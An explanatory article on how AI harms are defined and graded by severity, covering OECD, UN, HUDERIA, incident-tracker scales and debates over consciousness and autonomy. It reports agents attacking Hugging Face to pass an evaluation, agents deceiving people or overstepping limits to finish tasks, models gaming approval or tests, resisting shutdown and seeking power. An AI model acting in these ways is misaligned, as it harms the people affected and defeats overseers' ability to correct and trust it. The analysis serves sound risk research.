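# Ranking the harms of AI systems that are neither conscious nor self-willed

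## What it means to put an AI harm on a scale

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do harm without feeling or wanting anything. For example, police may arrest the wrong person because a face-recognition program misidentified them, or a fraudster may phone a mother using a copy of her daughter's voice. Governments, companies and researchers rank such harms by seriousness to decide where to act. Most rankings are based on judgments about how bad a harm is for each person, how many people it reaches, whether anyone can undo it, and how likely it is. The people who make these rankings come from fields such as human-rights law, safety engineering and computer security, and they often mean different things by the same word.

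### Harm, hazard, incident and risk

*Harm* means actual damage to people, property, institutions or the environment. A *hazard* is a condition or event that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. Working malware on a criminal's laptop is a hazard. If the criminal uses it to cut off a hospital's power, the outage is a harm.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets standards for AI policy, bases its reporting terms on this distinction between actual and possible harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an *AI incident* as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four kinds of harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of certain legal protections, and damage to property, communities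 or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) divides actual harm into three levels of increasing severity: the AI incident, the "serious AI incident" and the "AI disaster".

The word "indirectly" brings in harms that occur through a person's actions, such as when an officer acts on a bad match. The phrase "series of events" is more of a problem, because a register can count a wave of fraud with thousands of victims as one incident or as thousands. The number of incidents is therefore a poor guide to the amount of harm.

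A *risk* is a possible harm, judged by both its likelihood and its severity. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines it similarly, as does the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. But the OECD's 2026 guidance on responsible AI points out that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology counts good outcomes as well as bad ones under "risk". The OECD's own guidelines for multinational companies use the word only for adverse impacts on people, society and the environment. An ordinary corporate risk register instead lists dangers to the company, such as lawsuits, fines and lost customers. A ranking of AI harms has to be based on the harm to victims, because a harm that ruins them can cost the company that caused it very little.

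Likelihood and severity can also vary independently. In the OECD's example, an explosion at a chemical plant is a greater risk if the plant is in a densely populated area. The chance of an explosion may be the same as in open country, but the consequences are worse.

Finally, a *threat level* is a level on an ordered scale that someone assigns to a harm, a use of AI or a model, often with a response attached. AI companies and legislators use such levels, and some proposals borrow the form of the scales astronomers use to rate asteroids.

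### What grading is for

The oldest purpose of ranking harms is to decide which to prevent first. One such order of priority is in the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address all its problems at once should start with the most severe and with those that delay would make impossible to remedy. The company judges severity only by comparison with the other impacts it has found, so if its worst impact is a chatbot that misstates opening hours, it should still start with that.

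A relative ranking is enough for ordering a queue. Reporting needs a shared scale, because a regulator who receives reports from a hundred firms cannot use a grade that means "the worst thing at this company". The OECD wrote its incident definitions so that regulators in different countries could work from the same reference points. A ban also needs a fixed threshold, because it applies to every developer, including one who has nothing worse to compare the system with.

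A more routine use of a scale is to decide how much scrutiny a system deserves. The OECD advises companies to set thresholds for low, medium and high severity and likelihood, and to tie responses to them. A company with too many AI systems to study each one closely can screen every new system with a short questionnaire and send the worrying ones on for a full review. A crude scale is good enough for this screening if it errs on the side of sending too many systems to review.

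### Three routes to harm

Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks by how the damage comes about. In *malicious use*, someone sets out to cause harm with an AI system. Examples include fraud, sexual deepfakes, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. In a *malfunction*, the system fails to do what its developer or user intended, for example by inventing a fact, writing faulty code or giving misleading advice. *Systemic* risks arise when widespread deployment changes how people behave and how organisations work. For example, people may stop checking a machine's answers, or employers may hire fewer beginners. These harms can occur even if nobody means to cause harm and the system works as intended. In the AI Act, "systemic risk" instead means large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, however the harm comes about.

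How a harm arises does not determine how serious it is. Malfunctions alone range from a wrong date in a school essay to the loss of human control over powerful systems, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a risk's inclusion in their survey does not imply that it is likely or severe. They also concede that their three categories overlap and leave gaps. Loss of control is an example of the overlap. They class it as a malfunction, but their glossary includes *passive* loss of control, in which people come to rely so heavily on AI for important decisions that human control wears away. This seems much closer to a systemic effect, since nothing has malfunctioned.

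Their survey covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, so it excludes a police face-matching tool, which does one job. The 2026 edition also leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition discussed. The three routes are useful well beyond those limits. A face-matching tool, for example, can malfunction just as a chatbot can.

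### The three parts of severity

The usual way of judging severity comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which John Ruggie developed with mines, clothing factories and internet companies in mind. Principle 14 makes firms of every size responsible for respecting human rights, and even small firms can do severe damage. Under the UN commentary on that principle, severity depends on an impact's "scale, scope and irremediable character".

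A year later the United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an official guide to the principles, explained the three terms. Scale is the gravity of the impact. Scope is the number of people it affects or will affect, including people harmed later by slow damage such as pollution. Irremediable character means any limit on restoring victims to a position at least as good as the one they had before, and money is relevant only to the extent that it achieves this.

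An impact needs only one of these features to count as severe. This rule is important for AI, whose harms are often high on one feature and low on another. A wrongful imprisonment is grave but may affect only one person, while a small theft repeated across a country affects many people but harms each of them only slightly. If severity required all three features, neither would qualify. The United Nations adds that the features tend to go together, since graver or more widespread impacts are usually harder to put right. Delay can also turn a remediable harm into a lasting one. Workers whom a company has unfairly dismissed, for example, may have to move away to find other jobs, and reinstatement then comes too late.

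The guide gives severity precedence over probability. A company may not give a severe impact lower priority merely because it is unlikely; whether it may delay acting depends largely on whether the harm could still be remedied afterwards. An engineer used to multiplying severity by probability would find this odd, and applied strictly, the rule could lead a company to address unlikely dangers while common ones continued. But the guide concerns people's rights, and it likewise does not let a company offset a failure to respect rights in one area with a benefit it provides in another.

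### HUDERIA: the same test for AI

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, has applied this test to AI. Its method, HUDERIA, assesses AI's risks and impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute in London prepared the original proposal. The Council's Committee of Ministers approved the general methodology in February 2025 and the first part of a more detailed model, with worked lists of risk factors, in February 2026. Neither is legally binding.

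Under the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), assessors first describe the system's purpose, its data, the setting in which people will use it and whom it may affect. They note risk factors, which are conditions associated with a higher chance of harm but not necessarily causes of it. They then list the possible impacts and estimate the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of each one for each affected group. The first three together make up severity, a combination that comes from the UN Guiding Principles, according to a footnote.

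The Council of Europe adds detail to the UN wording. Under scale, assessors consider who would suffer more than others from the same harm. Under scope, they consider the number of people, the time frame, and *exposure*, the proportion of a group that the system harms. A faulty model for allocating public benefits may affect a small share of the population but a very large share of the poor. Assessors also look for cumulative effects, including those that appear only when several systems do similar work alongside each other. The Council's examples of reach range from a chatbot at a charity with 60 employees to a state identity platform that serves more than 50 million people. These figures are the number of people a system affects, and the number it harms can be no higher and is often much lower.

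Assessors then triage the systems, and those with trivial or improbable impacts need no further study. For the others, they ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks, whether an existing method would solve the problem better, and whether the use is compatible with human rights. If the use is incompatible with human rights, the project should stop. For systems that pose significant risks, the assessors may consult the people affected, repeat the estimates in more depth and draw up a plan. The plan first tries to avoid the harm, then to reduce it, then to restore the victims, and compensates them only when nothing else works.

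HUDERIA is meant to suit a town council as well as a national health insurer, so the Council of Europe lets each team decide how to combine the variables, whether by calculation, in a matrix or through written rules. It suggests that teams consider grave effects on few people as well as slight effects on many. For democracy and the rule of law, it singles out wide and long-lasting effects. Two competent teams could therefore follow the method faithfully and put the same system on different levels.

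In HUDERIA, the Council, like the United Nations, uses "scale" for what most readers would call gravity and "scope" for what they would call scale. This makes "large-scale harm" easy to misread, because in everyday English it reaches many people, but in these documents it could be a terrible thing that happens to one. From here on, the words have the meanings in the first two columns below.

| Term from here on | Meaning | United Nations term | Council of Europe term |
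|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | How bad a harm is for each person or thing that suffers it | Scale | Scale |
| Scale | How many people, places or institutions a harm reaches | Scope | Scope (which also takes in vulnerability and time frame) |
| Reversibility | How far victims or society can return to their earlier position or its equivalent | Irremediable character | Reversibility |
| Severity | Gravity, scale and reversibility taken together | Severity | Severity |

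### Four cases to grade

Definitions like these are harder to apply than they look. The four cases below are invented, with round figures, and differ enough to be hard to place on any scale.

In Case 1, the false match, face-recognition software matches a suspect's picture to an innocent person. Police arrest the person, who spends a week in jail before anyone finds the mistake. The route to harm is malfunction, but an officer contributes by trusting the output without enough checking, a habit that Bengio and colleagues call automation bias.

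*Case 2, the voice fraud.* Criminals clone the voices of relatives and persuade 50,000 people to send $3,000 each, $150 million in all. This is malicious use. Bengio and colleagues cite documented cases in which executives transferred millions to impostors and ordinary people sent smaller sums to a supposed loved one. They also cite a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. They found no reliable totals, partly because embarrassed victims stay silent, so a real assessor would usually have to guess the total loss, which this invented case states.

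*Case 3, the blackout.* Criminals use malware written by AI to cut a region's power for two weeks. Two hundred people die and the region loses $5 billion. This too is malicious use, and it raises the question of how much of the harm to attribute to the AI. Bengio and colleagues use the term *marginal risk* for the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools. If the criminals could have written the malware without AI, the marginal risk was small, but the blackout is just as severe. Grading the harm is therefore separate from grading the AI's share in it.

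*Case 4, the slow handover.* Over twenty years, institutions hand hiring, lending, the selection of news and official decisions to AI systems, one sensible step at a time, until people can no longer take them back. The route is systemic. There is no attacker, and every system may work as its makers intended. The case would be hard to record in an incident register because it has no date. HUDERIA's questions about cumulative effects fit it better, but a team assessing a single lending tool will not see the combined effect of all the systems. Nobody can put a number of victims or a sum of money on the case without first deciding what exactly people lose when they can no longer take such decisions back.

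## Why a machine needs no consciousness or will of its own to do grave harm

The harm in the four cases did not depend on what an AI system felt or wanted. The face-recognition software misidentified a person without intending any harm, and the blackout would have killed as many people whether or not the AI that wrote the malware felt anything. Films and news stories often present the danger as starting when a machine "wakes up". The neuroscientist VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, calls the idea that conscious AI would doom humanity a media trope and attributes it to confusing consciousness with intelligence. People often also conflate these with working without supervision and having aims of one's own.

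### Intelligence, consciousness, autonomy and will

In AI research, *intelligence* means ability. VanRullen uses Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, which measures intelligence by how well an agent achieves goals across many environments. *Consciousness* means having subjective experience. Outsiders can test a system's ability much more easily than its experience. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, expect scientists to keep improving their tests of AI, but say that someone must still interpret the results before calling them consciousness, and that others can always dispute the interpretation.

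Some abilities have names that suggest experience, such as situational awareness, which is a model's capacity to report facts about itself, such as that someone is testing it, and to act accordingly. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), researchers study it purely as behaviour. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test would be dangerous whether or not it felt anything. Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) similarly separates functional consciousness, which should grow with a system's intelligence and so matters for safety, from phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself.

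*Operational autonomy* means carrying out many steps of a task without human direction at each step, as a self-driving car does to some extent. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) describes such a car as having a main goal, to travel from A to B, and revising its route as it predicts what will happen on the road. But a passenger chose B, whereas a car with a *will of its own* would pursue a destination that no person had given it. Engineers who call a system autonomous usually mean only that it can work unsupervised, while philosophers tend to mean something closer to self-government. People who confuse the two meanings will mistake ordinary automation for rebellion.

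Learning systems make this distinction less clear. Developers train a modern model rather than writing down its aims one by one, and training can leave it with an objective that nobody chose. Under the definition used here, a model with such an objective has a will of its own, though a thin one, but this doesn't imply that it has feelings.

### The argument, premise by premise

With the terms separated, the argument is short:

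1. How much harm an AI system does to others depends on what it does and what it enables people to do.
2. The abilities involved do not require experience.
3. People, faulty objectives or heavy reliance can turn those abilities towards harm.
4. So an AI system can do grave harm without experience and without ends of its own.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that catastrophic risk from AI requires no consciousness, hostility or explicit intention to harm.

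Premise 1 is close to common sense. Rieck, in *Consciousness Is Overrated Anyway (for AI)*, observes that a boot stamping on someone hurts whether or not its wearer is capable of reflection. Tamlyn Hunt, a philosopher who works on consciousness, makes the same point in Scientific American's *Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous* with a nuclear bomb, which feels nothing and can kill millions.

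A bomb cannot adapt, but much of the fear of AI concerns systems that can. Hammond (2026), in *Time to take AI consciousness seriously*, contrasts a rockslide with a stalker who plans an ambush and takes far more thought to guard against. The stalker is more dangerous because he can watch, predict and adapt, and a machine with these abilities but no conscious experience would be just as hard to escape. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom VanRullen quotes, imagines analysing a program and finding that it will destroy humanity. Learning that the program is also conscious would not change that forecast.

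The premise covers only harm that AI systems do to others. It leaves out the harm people could do to an AI system if it could suffer, because that harm would depend entirely on what the system felt.

Premise 2 is more open to dispute, because nobody knows what consciousness is for. Rieck gives the example of an ant colony, which finds efficient paths although each ant processes very little information. Rieck assumes that the colony as a whole feels nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, offer an analogy in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A robot arm works without the blood that a human arm needs, and they suggest that a machine may similarly plan without the conscious experience that people may rely on to plan. The analogy cannot show that planning is like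 lifting in this respect, and they call their view a best guess.

Consciousness scientists disagree about whether AI could be conscious. Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi argued in *Nature* in 2026 that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objects that they define intelligence as doing or performing functions, which covers anything a cognitive scientist could measure. On that definition, every ability a machine displays counts as more intelligence, and no experiment could count as evidence of consciousness. Fleming adds that if biology matters, it might matter for goal-directed planning and imagination as well as for experience, in which case it would also limit what machines can do.

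Fleming's objection weakens the confident claim that AI is not conscious, but premise 2 does not need that claim. The premise is only that harmful abilities can exist without experience. Hammond thinks people should take seriously the possibility that chatbots feel something, but even if they do, it would not follow that the feeling helps them write malware. Hardly anyone believes that a program needs an inner life to compare two photographs or copy a voice. The need for experience is in doubt only for the most advanced abilities, which no machine has yet shown.

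### Harm by obedience

Premise 3 concerns where the machine's direction comes from. Bengio and colleagues distinguish three routes to harm: malfunction, malicious use and systemic harm. A malfunction may need no direction. In malicious use, the direction comes from the user, and in systemic harm it comes from the many people who each have a reason to rely on the machine.

A faulty objective is a subtler source of harm. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025), named after the spaceship computer in the film *2001* that kills its crew to complete its mission, argues that obedience may be more dangerous than rebellion. People are bad at stating exactly what they want, and a system that optimises hard for what they stated can damage everything they left out. For instance, an instruction to maximise profit does not forbid an AI agent from interfering with regulators. The paper's examples from outside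 fiction are trading algorithms that set off a sudden market crash while optimising for speed and profit, YouTube recommendations that promoted controversy because it kept people watching, and military simulations in which drones might disable a communication link that blocked their mission.

The crash and the recommendations are stronger examples than the drones, because they involved systems in real use, while the drones come from simulations. The word "obedience" also doesn't quite fit every case. Brookings describes training by human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model may learn to win approval instead of being truthful. Such a model does what its training rewarded, not what anyone asked for. This is a failure to specify the aim, and it can become hard to distinguish from the thin kind of will described above. Neither requires the system to experience anything,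 and Brookings is right to warn that governments will respond late to harms that are already happening if they treat consciousness as the threshold for real danger.

An AI system can also do harm by following instructions correctly, if its users intend harm. The voice-cloning tool in Case 2 does exactly what the criminals using it ask. Making AI follow instructions more faithfully would not protect those 50,000 victims unless the system also refused some requests.

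### Would consciousness change the risk?

The argument shows that grave harm does not require consciousness, but not whether consciousness would reduce or increase the danger. VanRullen examines this question for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. He sets misuse aside, because the danger there comes mainly from the users, and considers systems whose own objectives conflict with human interests.

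VanRullen treats intelligence and consciousness as separate axes and argues that, to a first approximation, existential risk rises with intelligence and does not change with consciousness. To show why, he imagines a magic wand that makes an existing AI system conscious without changing its intelligence. He says the result would be a conscious creature about as clever as a cockroach or a mouse, and it is hard to see how that would lead to doomsday.

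The comparison with a mouse is out of date. Fleming, writing a year later, describes staggering advances in mathematics by AI within a few weeks, which are far beyond a mouse's abilities. VanRullen himself calls the analogy deceptive. His argument still holds because the wand adds no ability, so a system that could already do enormous damage could do the same damage after the wand is waved over it. But it no longer follows that today's systems are too limited to worry about.

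VanRullen also gives reasons for thinking that present systems are not conscious. Many theories hold that consciousness requires what he calls grounding, which is a set of learned links between symbols and the senses, actions and memories that go with them. A person who says "chocolate" can recall how it smells, while a language model has mostly learned which words appear near it. He considers it reasonable but unproven that experience needs grounding and that current models lack it. His main conclusion would hold even if today's systems were already conscious.

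VanRullen thinks consciousness might matter indirectly in two ways. The first would lower the risk. Empathy means sharing and understanding what another being feels, and a system that feels nothing cannot share a feeling. A conscious AI might therefore avoid hurting people because it understood pain, and not merely because its training penalised hurting them. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, whom he quotes, calls computers without this capacity "sociopaths". At least two companies say they want to build conscious AI partly for safety.

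The weak point of this proposal is the inference that a machine with conscious experience would be kind. VanRullen concedes that empathy for humans may also need a humanlike body or an ability to model other minds, and he notes that the people who built nuclear arsenals were conscious. Torturers also understand pain, yet they inflict it. The proposal is a hope without a method, because nobody has a conscious machine on which to test it.

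Consciousness might raise the risk if some advanced abilities cannot exist without it, a hypothesis VanRullen calls *conscious supremacy*. These might include deliberate reasoning, forming new concepts and monitoring one's own thinking. If the hypothesis is right, developers could not build superhuman AI without adding consciousness, on purpose or by accident, and the most dangerous systems would all be conscious. Even then, the danger would come from the abilities that consciousness made possible.

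If conscious supremacy were true, premise 2 would fail for the most capable systems, and some routes to extinction would require a conscious machine. The false match, the fraud and the blackout could still happen without one.

### What people believe about AI minds

Beliefs about AI consciousness can cause harm even when they are false. VanRullen describes users who become attached to chatbots, some of whom have suffered psychosis, and warns that a user might hurt someone for the supposed good of an AI. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) cautions that operators who think a malfunctioning system is conscious may hesitate to alter it or switch it off. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Hendrycks fears that people at AI companies who imagine a universe full of blissful AIs might risk human extinction to bring it about.

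The opposite error, treating a conscious AI system as a mindless tool, might cause suffering on a large scale. VanRullen adds that an otherwise harmless system might turn on people because they had mistreated it. The remedies for the two errors conflict, since one group of users would need to hear that their AI only seems conscious and the other that its welfare matters.

Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, proposes to escape the dilemma by building AI that no theory of consciousness could plausibly apply to. His view is nearly the reverse of Graziano's. A system with good reason to believe that it feels nothing would have no welfare to protect, so it could not cite its own suffering as a reason to refuse shutdown or seek power. People could also retire or retrain it with a clear conscience.

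Hoel's proposal would remove one reason a system might resist control, but possibly not the main one. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that staying on and gaining resources can help a system finish a task even when it values neither for its own sake. A system with no regard for itself could still resist shutdown because shutdown would leave the task undone. Hoel accepts that deception, loopholes in training and human misuse would remain. Graziano's and Hoel's opposite predictions both rest on guesses about how a machine would reason from what it feels, or from what it believes it feels, so neither gives an assessor reason to rate a harm higher or lower.

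### How much autonomy does the gravest harm need?

Autonomy has a better claim to matter. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that the most likely route from unintended AI behaviour to existential catastrophe runs through systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
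- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: that model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

The conditions distinguish between systems that people often group together. A thermostat does not plan, while AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans but has no strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the board. None of the conditions requires conscious experience. To decide whether a system plans, Carlsmith asks only whether describing it as planning predicts its behavior well.

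Carlsmith joins these properties to a chain of six claims about the years up to 2070. Such systems become feasible, and people have strong incentives to build them. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use. Some systems then do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total. Their power-seeking grows until humanity as a whole has permanently lost power, and that loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that all six claims were true at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later, and called the estimate subjective and highly unstable.

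Carlsmith singles out power-seeking because power helps with almost any objective, and because a system seeking it would work against anyone who tried to stop it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread. He accepts that an AI system that does not seek power can do a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has, and it will not fight back when people intervene. He therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to contain the problem before it became existential.

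One reply is that the machine need not meet all three conditions itself, because people can supply the planning and the strategy. Suppose a state intelligence service owns a system that is better than any human at intrusion, persuasion and analysis but never acts on its own initiative. Its officers choose the aims, judge when to act and when to hide, and shield the system from interference. If they used it to take lasting control of the world, everyone else would lose their future as completely as in Carlsmith's scenario. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a modest precedent, since it had no strategy of its own and the people behind it did the planning.

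A defender of Carlsmith could rightly answer that the officers and their system together have all three properties, so the agency has only moved. But that move changes what would prevent the disaster. Police work, access controls and treaties can restrain people, while changing a machine's learned objectives requires different training. A human group can also supervise only so many systems, and its members have to communicate, which gives others a chance to detect them.

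It is harder to show that such a regime would last forever, because rulers die, quarrel and depend on subordinates. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step towards an existential outcome, including the failure to recover, needs its own evidence. For human-directed catastrophe, permanence is the step with the least evidence. Carlsmith's narrower claim that unintended AI behaviour is most likely to end in existential catastrophe if the system seeks power therefore still stands. But that claim does not imply that grave harm, or even catastrophe in general, requires a power-seeking system, and Carlsmith says he is examining one worry among several.

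Turchin and Denkenberger classify possible global catastrophes, by which they mean human extinction or the end of civilisation, by how powerful the AI is and whose agency causes the disaster. Their levels of power run from *narrow* systems that are good at particular tasks, through *young* AI somewhat above human level, to *mature* AI that has taken over the world. The table below gives some of their examples.

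| Where the agency lies | Example from Turchin and Denkenberger | Level of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | A wrong command to a robotic army | Narrow |
| Human malice | AI in dangerous biotechnology | Narrow |
| Humans taking a calculated risk | Early adoption of untested AI | Narrow |
| The AI, with aims that conflict with people's | AI kills humans to gain world domination | Young |
| An AI that serves malevolent people | A doomsday weapon for global blackmail | Young |
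| Many agents interacting | An automated economy that no longer needs people | Narrow |
| None | AI-designed entertainment or drugs so addictive that populations decline | Narrow |

Almost all the examples at the narrow level fall under human agency, many agents or no agent. Machines with aims of their own predominate only at higher levels. The sorting is meant to help people decide whether to direct prevention at scientists, states, society or the AI itself.

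The classification lists possibilities, some of them far-fetched, and Turchin and Denkenberger leave the probabilities to later work. They also say that malicious software built on narrow AI would probably not cause extinction if it struck only one domain, such as power or transport. Still, a catastrophe without machine agency is at least coherent, and later classifications also include it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) characterises chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as intentional and driven by humans. The model contributes through its competence, so making it more reliable could make the weapon more dangerous.

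### Autonomy in the four cases

The false match requires no autonomy, since the software compares pictures and an officer makes the arrest. The voice fraud does not require it either, because criminals can make the calls themselves with a cloned voice, although software that held the conversations would let a smaller gang reach as many people. The blackout requires only AI that writes code on request. Malware that found its own way through a power company's network would have some operational autonomy, but the criminals would still have chosen the target.

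Only the slow handover of influence from people to AI systems requires autonomy, and it doesn't require much. For it to happen, institutions have to let systems screen applicants or refuse loans without a person deciding each case, but no single system has to plan far ahead or want power.

Developers have built agents, AI systems that work for long periods unaided. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that they were trying to get past a hacking evaluation. OpenAI did not know what they were doing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

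That is clearly operational autonomy. Whether it is also a will of its own depends on which aim one considers, because people had set the evaluation but nobody had told the agents to attack another company. Shortly before the attack, the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had described a similar pattern. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. On that evidence, agents were already choosing harmful means, but nobody had seen them seek power in the way Carlsmith fears.

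The distinction made no difference to the damage Hugging Face suffered. Autonomy matters to the victims of a failure mainly because it leaves people less time to step in. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* draws this point from the work of Bengio and colleagues. An unsupervised agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices, which is one reason some threat-level systems treat autonomy as a separate criterion.

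## Gravity and scale: how bad a harm is and how many it reaches

An AI agent that repeats a mistake ten thousand times does more harm than one that makes it once, even if no single victim is worse off. The harm is larger in scale but no graver. Anyone who gives such a harm a single grade has to decide how far the number of victims can make up for low gravity. People who write grading scales usually make this decision in the definitions of the levels, where few readers look for it.

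### A rubric with five levels

The best-documented scale for AI incidents began as a list of kinds of harm from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, separated tangible harms, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible ones. Injury, financial loss and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment are tangible. Hateful or false content, discrimination and violations of privacy, rights or democratic norms are intangible. When CSET's staff sorted about 100 incidents by hand, they agreed most readily about deaths and often disagreed about whether an intangible harm had happened. In one incident, an AI camera filming a Scottish football match kept mistaking the referee's bald head for the ball, and it was unclear whether this had harmed the fans or the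 referee or only annoyed them.

Hoffmann and Frase left the severity and spread of harm to later work. CSET had already tried a single severity grade, and the results are in the *CSETv0* listing of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, mostly news stories, about AI systems doing harm. CSET's annotators graded 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and could not decide on 16. "Severe" meant that a small number of people died or suffered grave injuries, and "critical" meant that many died, so the top two levels differed mainly in the number of victims. The definitions also covered harm that nearly happened, so a near miss could get the same grade as a death.

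In 2024 the researcher Simon Mylius wrote a scale with separate levels for each of CSET's kinds of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) adapted it so that 272 experts could rate 24 AI risks, and published the full wording. Four of its ten columns are condensed here.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Human and civil rights | Democratic norms |
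|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor inconveniences | None, or slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant to severe restrictions on thousands of people | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions |
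| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations to near-total suppression, for hundreds of thousands to millions | Breakdown of institutions and authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Complete abolition of rights, up to a global catastrophe | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

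When an event could do several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told the experts to use the highest level that applied. A disaster that kills 500 people therefore gets a 4, whether or not it also ruins a bank and exposes two million medical records.

### Sixteen hundred incidents graded by a language model

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses the same family of scales daily to classify incidents in the AI Incident Database. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the total at 1,600 incidents. Atherton (2026) counted 148 new entries in the database between the start of May and the end of July 2026, though some concerned older events that editors had only then worked through.

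*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a language model grades the severity of harms. The model first summarises the reports on an incident and lists the harms they mention. In a separate step, it rates the severity of each harm from that list alone, because journalists' commentary had been skewing the ratings. Mylius originally used a scale from 0 to 10 but, according to the AI Incident Tracker's June 2025 update, replaced it with a scale from 1 to 5 and tried to remove ambiguities from the definitions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now lists 13 kinds of harm. The three added to the original ten are psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and "epistemic" harm, which roughly means damage to people's ability to know what is true.

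The tracker's counts are easy to misread. One incident can appear under several kinds of harm, so adding the columns can count it more than once. "Negligible" includes incidents with no harm of that kind, so a high negligible count doesn't show that there were many small harms. The reports are voluntary, and Hoffmann and Frase found in 2023 that more than 99% of them were in English. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that fraud and manipulation made up a growing share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025, which could reflect more fraud, more reporting of fraud, or both.

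The tracker also grades incidents one at a time, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs. It probably undercounts environmental damage for the same reason. An older version of the tracker, described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, rated only one incident above negligible for direct environmental damage. People rarely report the electricity that data centres use as an incident.

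In early spot-checks of the grades' reliability, Mylius estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, on the 0-to-10 scale then in use. In a later trial, reported in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently graded ten incidents for ten kinds of harm, giving 100 ratings each. The researchers compared the ratings using quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 4 is penalised nine times as heavily as a 1 against a 2. The score is one minus the ratio of the total penalty to the penalty expected by chance, so perfect agreement scores 1 and chance-level agreement scores 0.

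The two reviewers' kappa was 0.31, so their weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would have given. Some of this may come from the sample, because a typical incident involves only one or two of the ten kinds of harm, and agreeing on a long run of 1s raises kappa little. The tracker's main claim for its model is that it agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. Several models did match or beat the human score, but this is less impressive given that the score was low and the same reviewers wrote the agreed answers that the models had to match.

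More data alone will not fix this. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analysed a version of the tracker with 44,940 ratings, 30 for each of 1,498 incidents, because the model rated direct, indirect and inferred harm separately for each of ten kinds of harm. A large sample averages out random errors, but if a level's definition is vague and the model misapplies it in the same way every time, the error stays in the average.

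### Grading the first three cases

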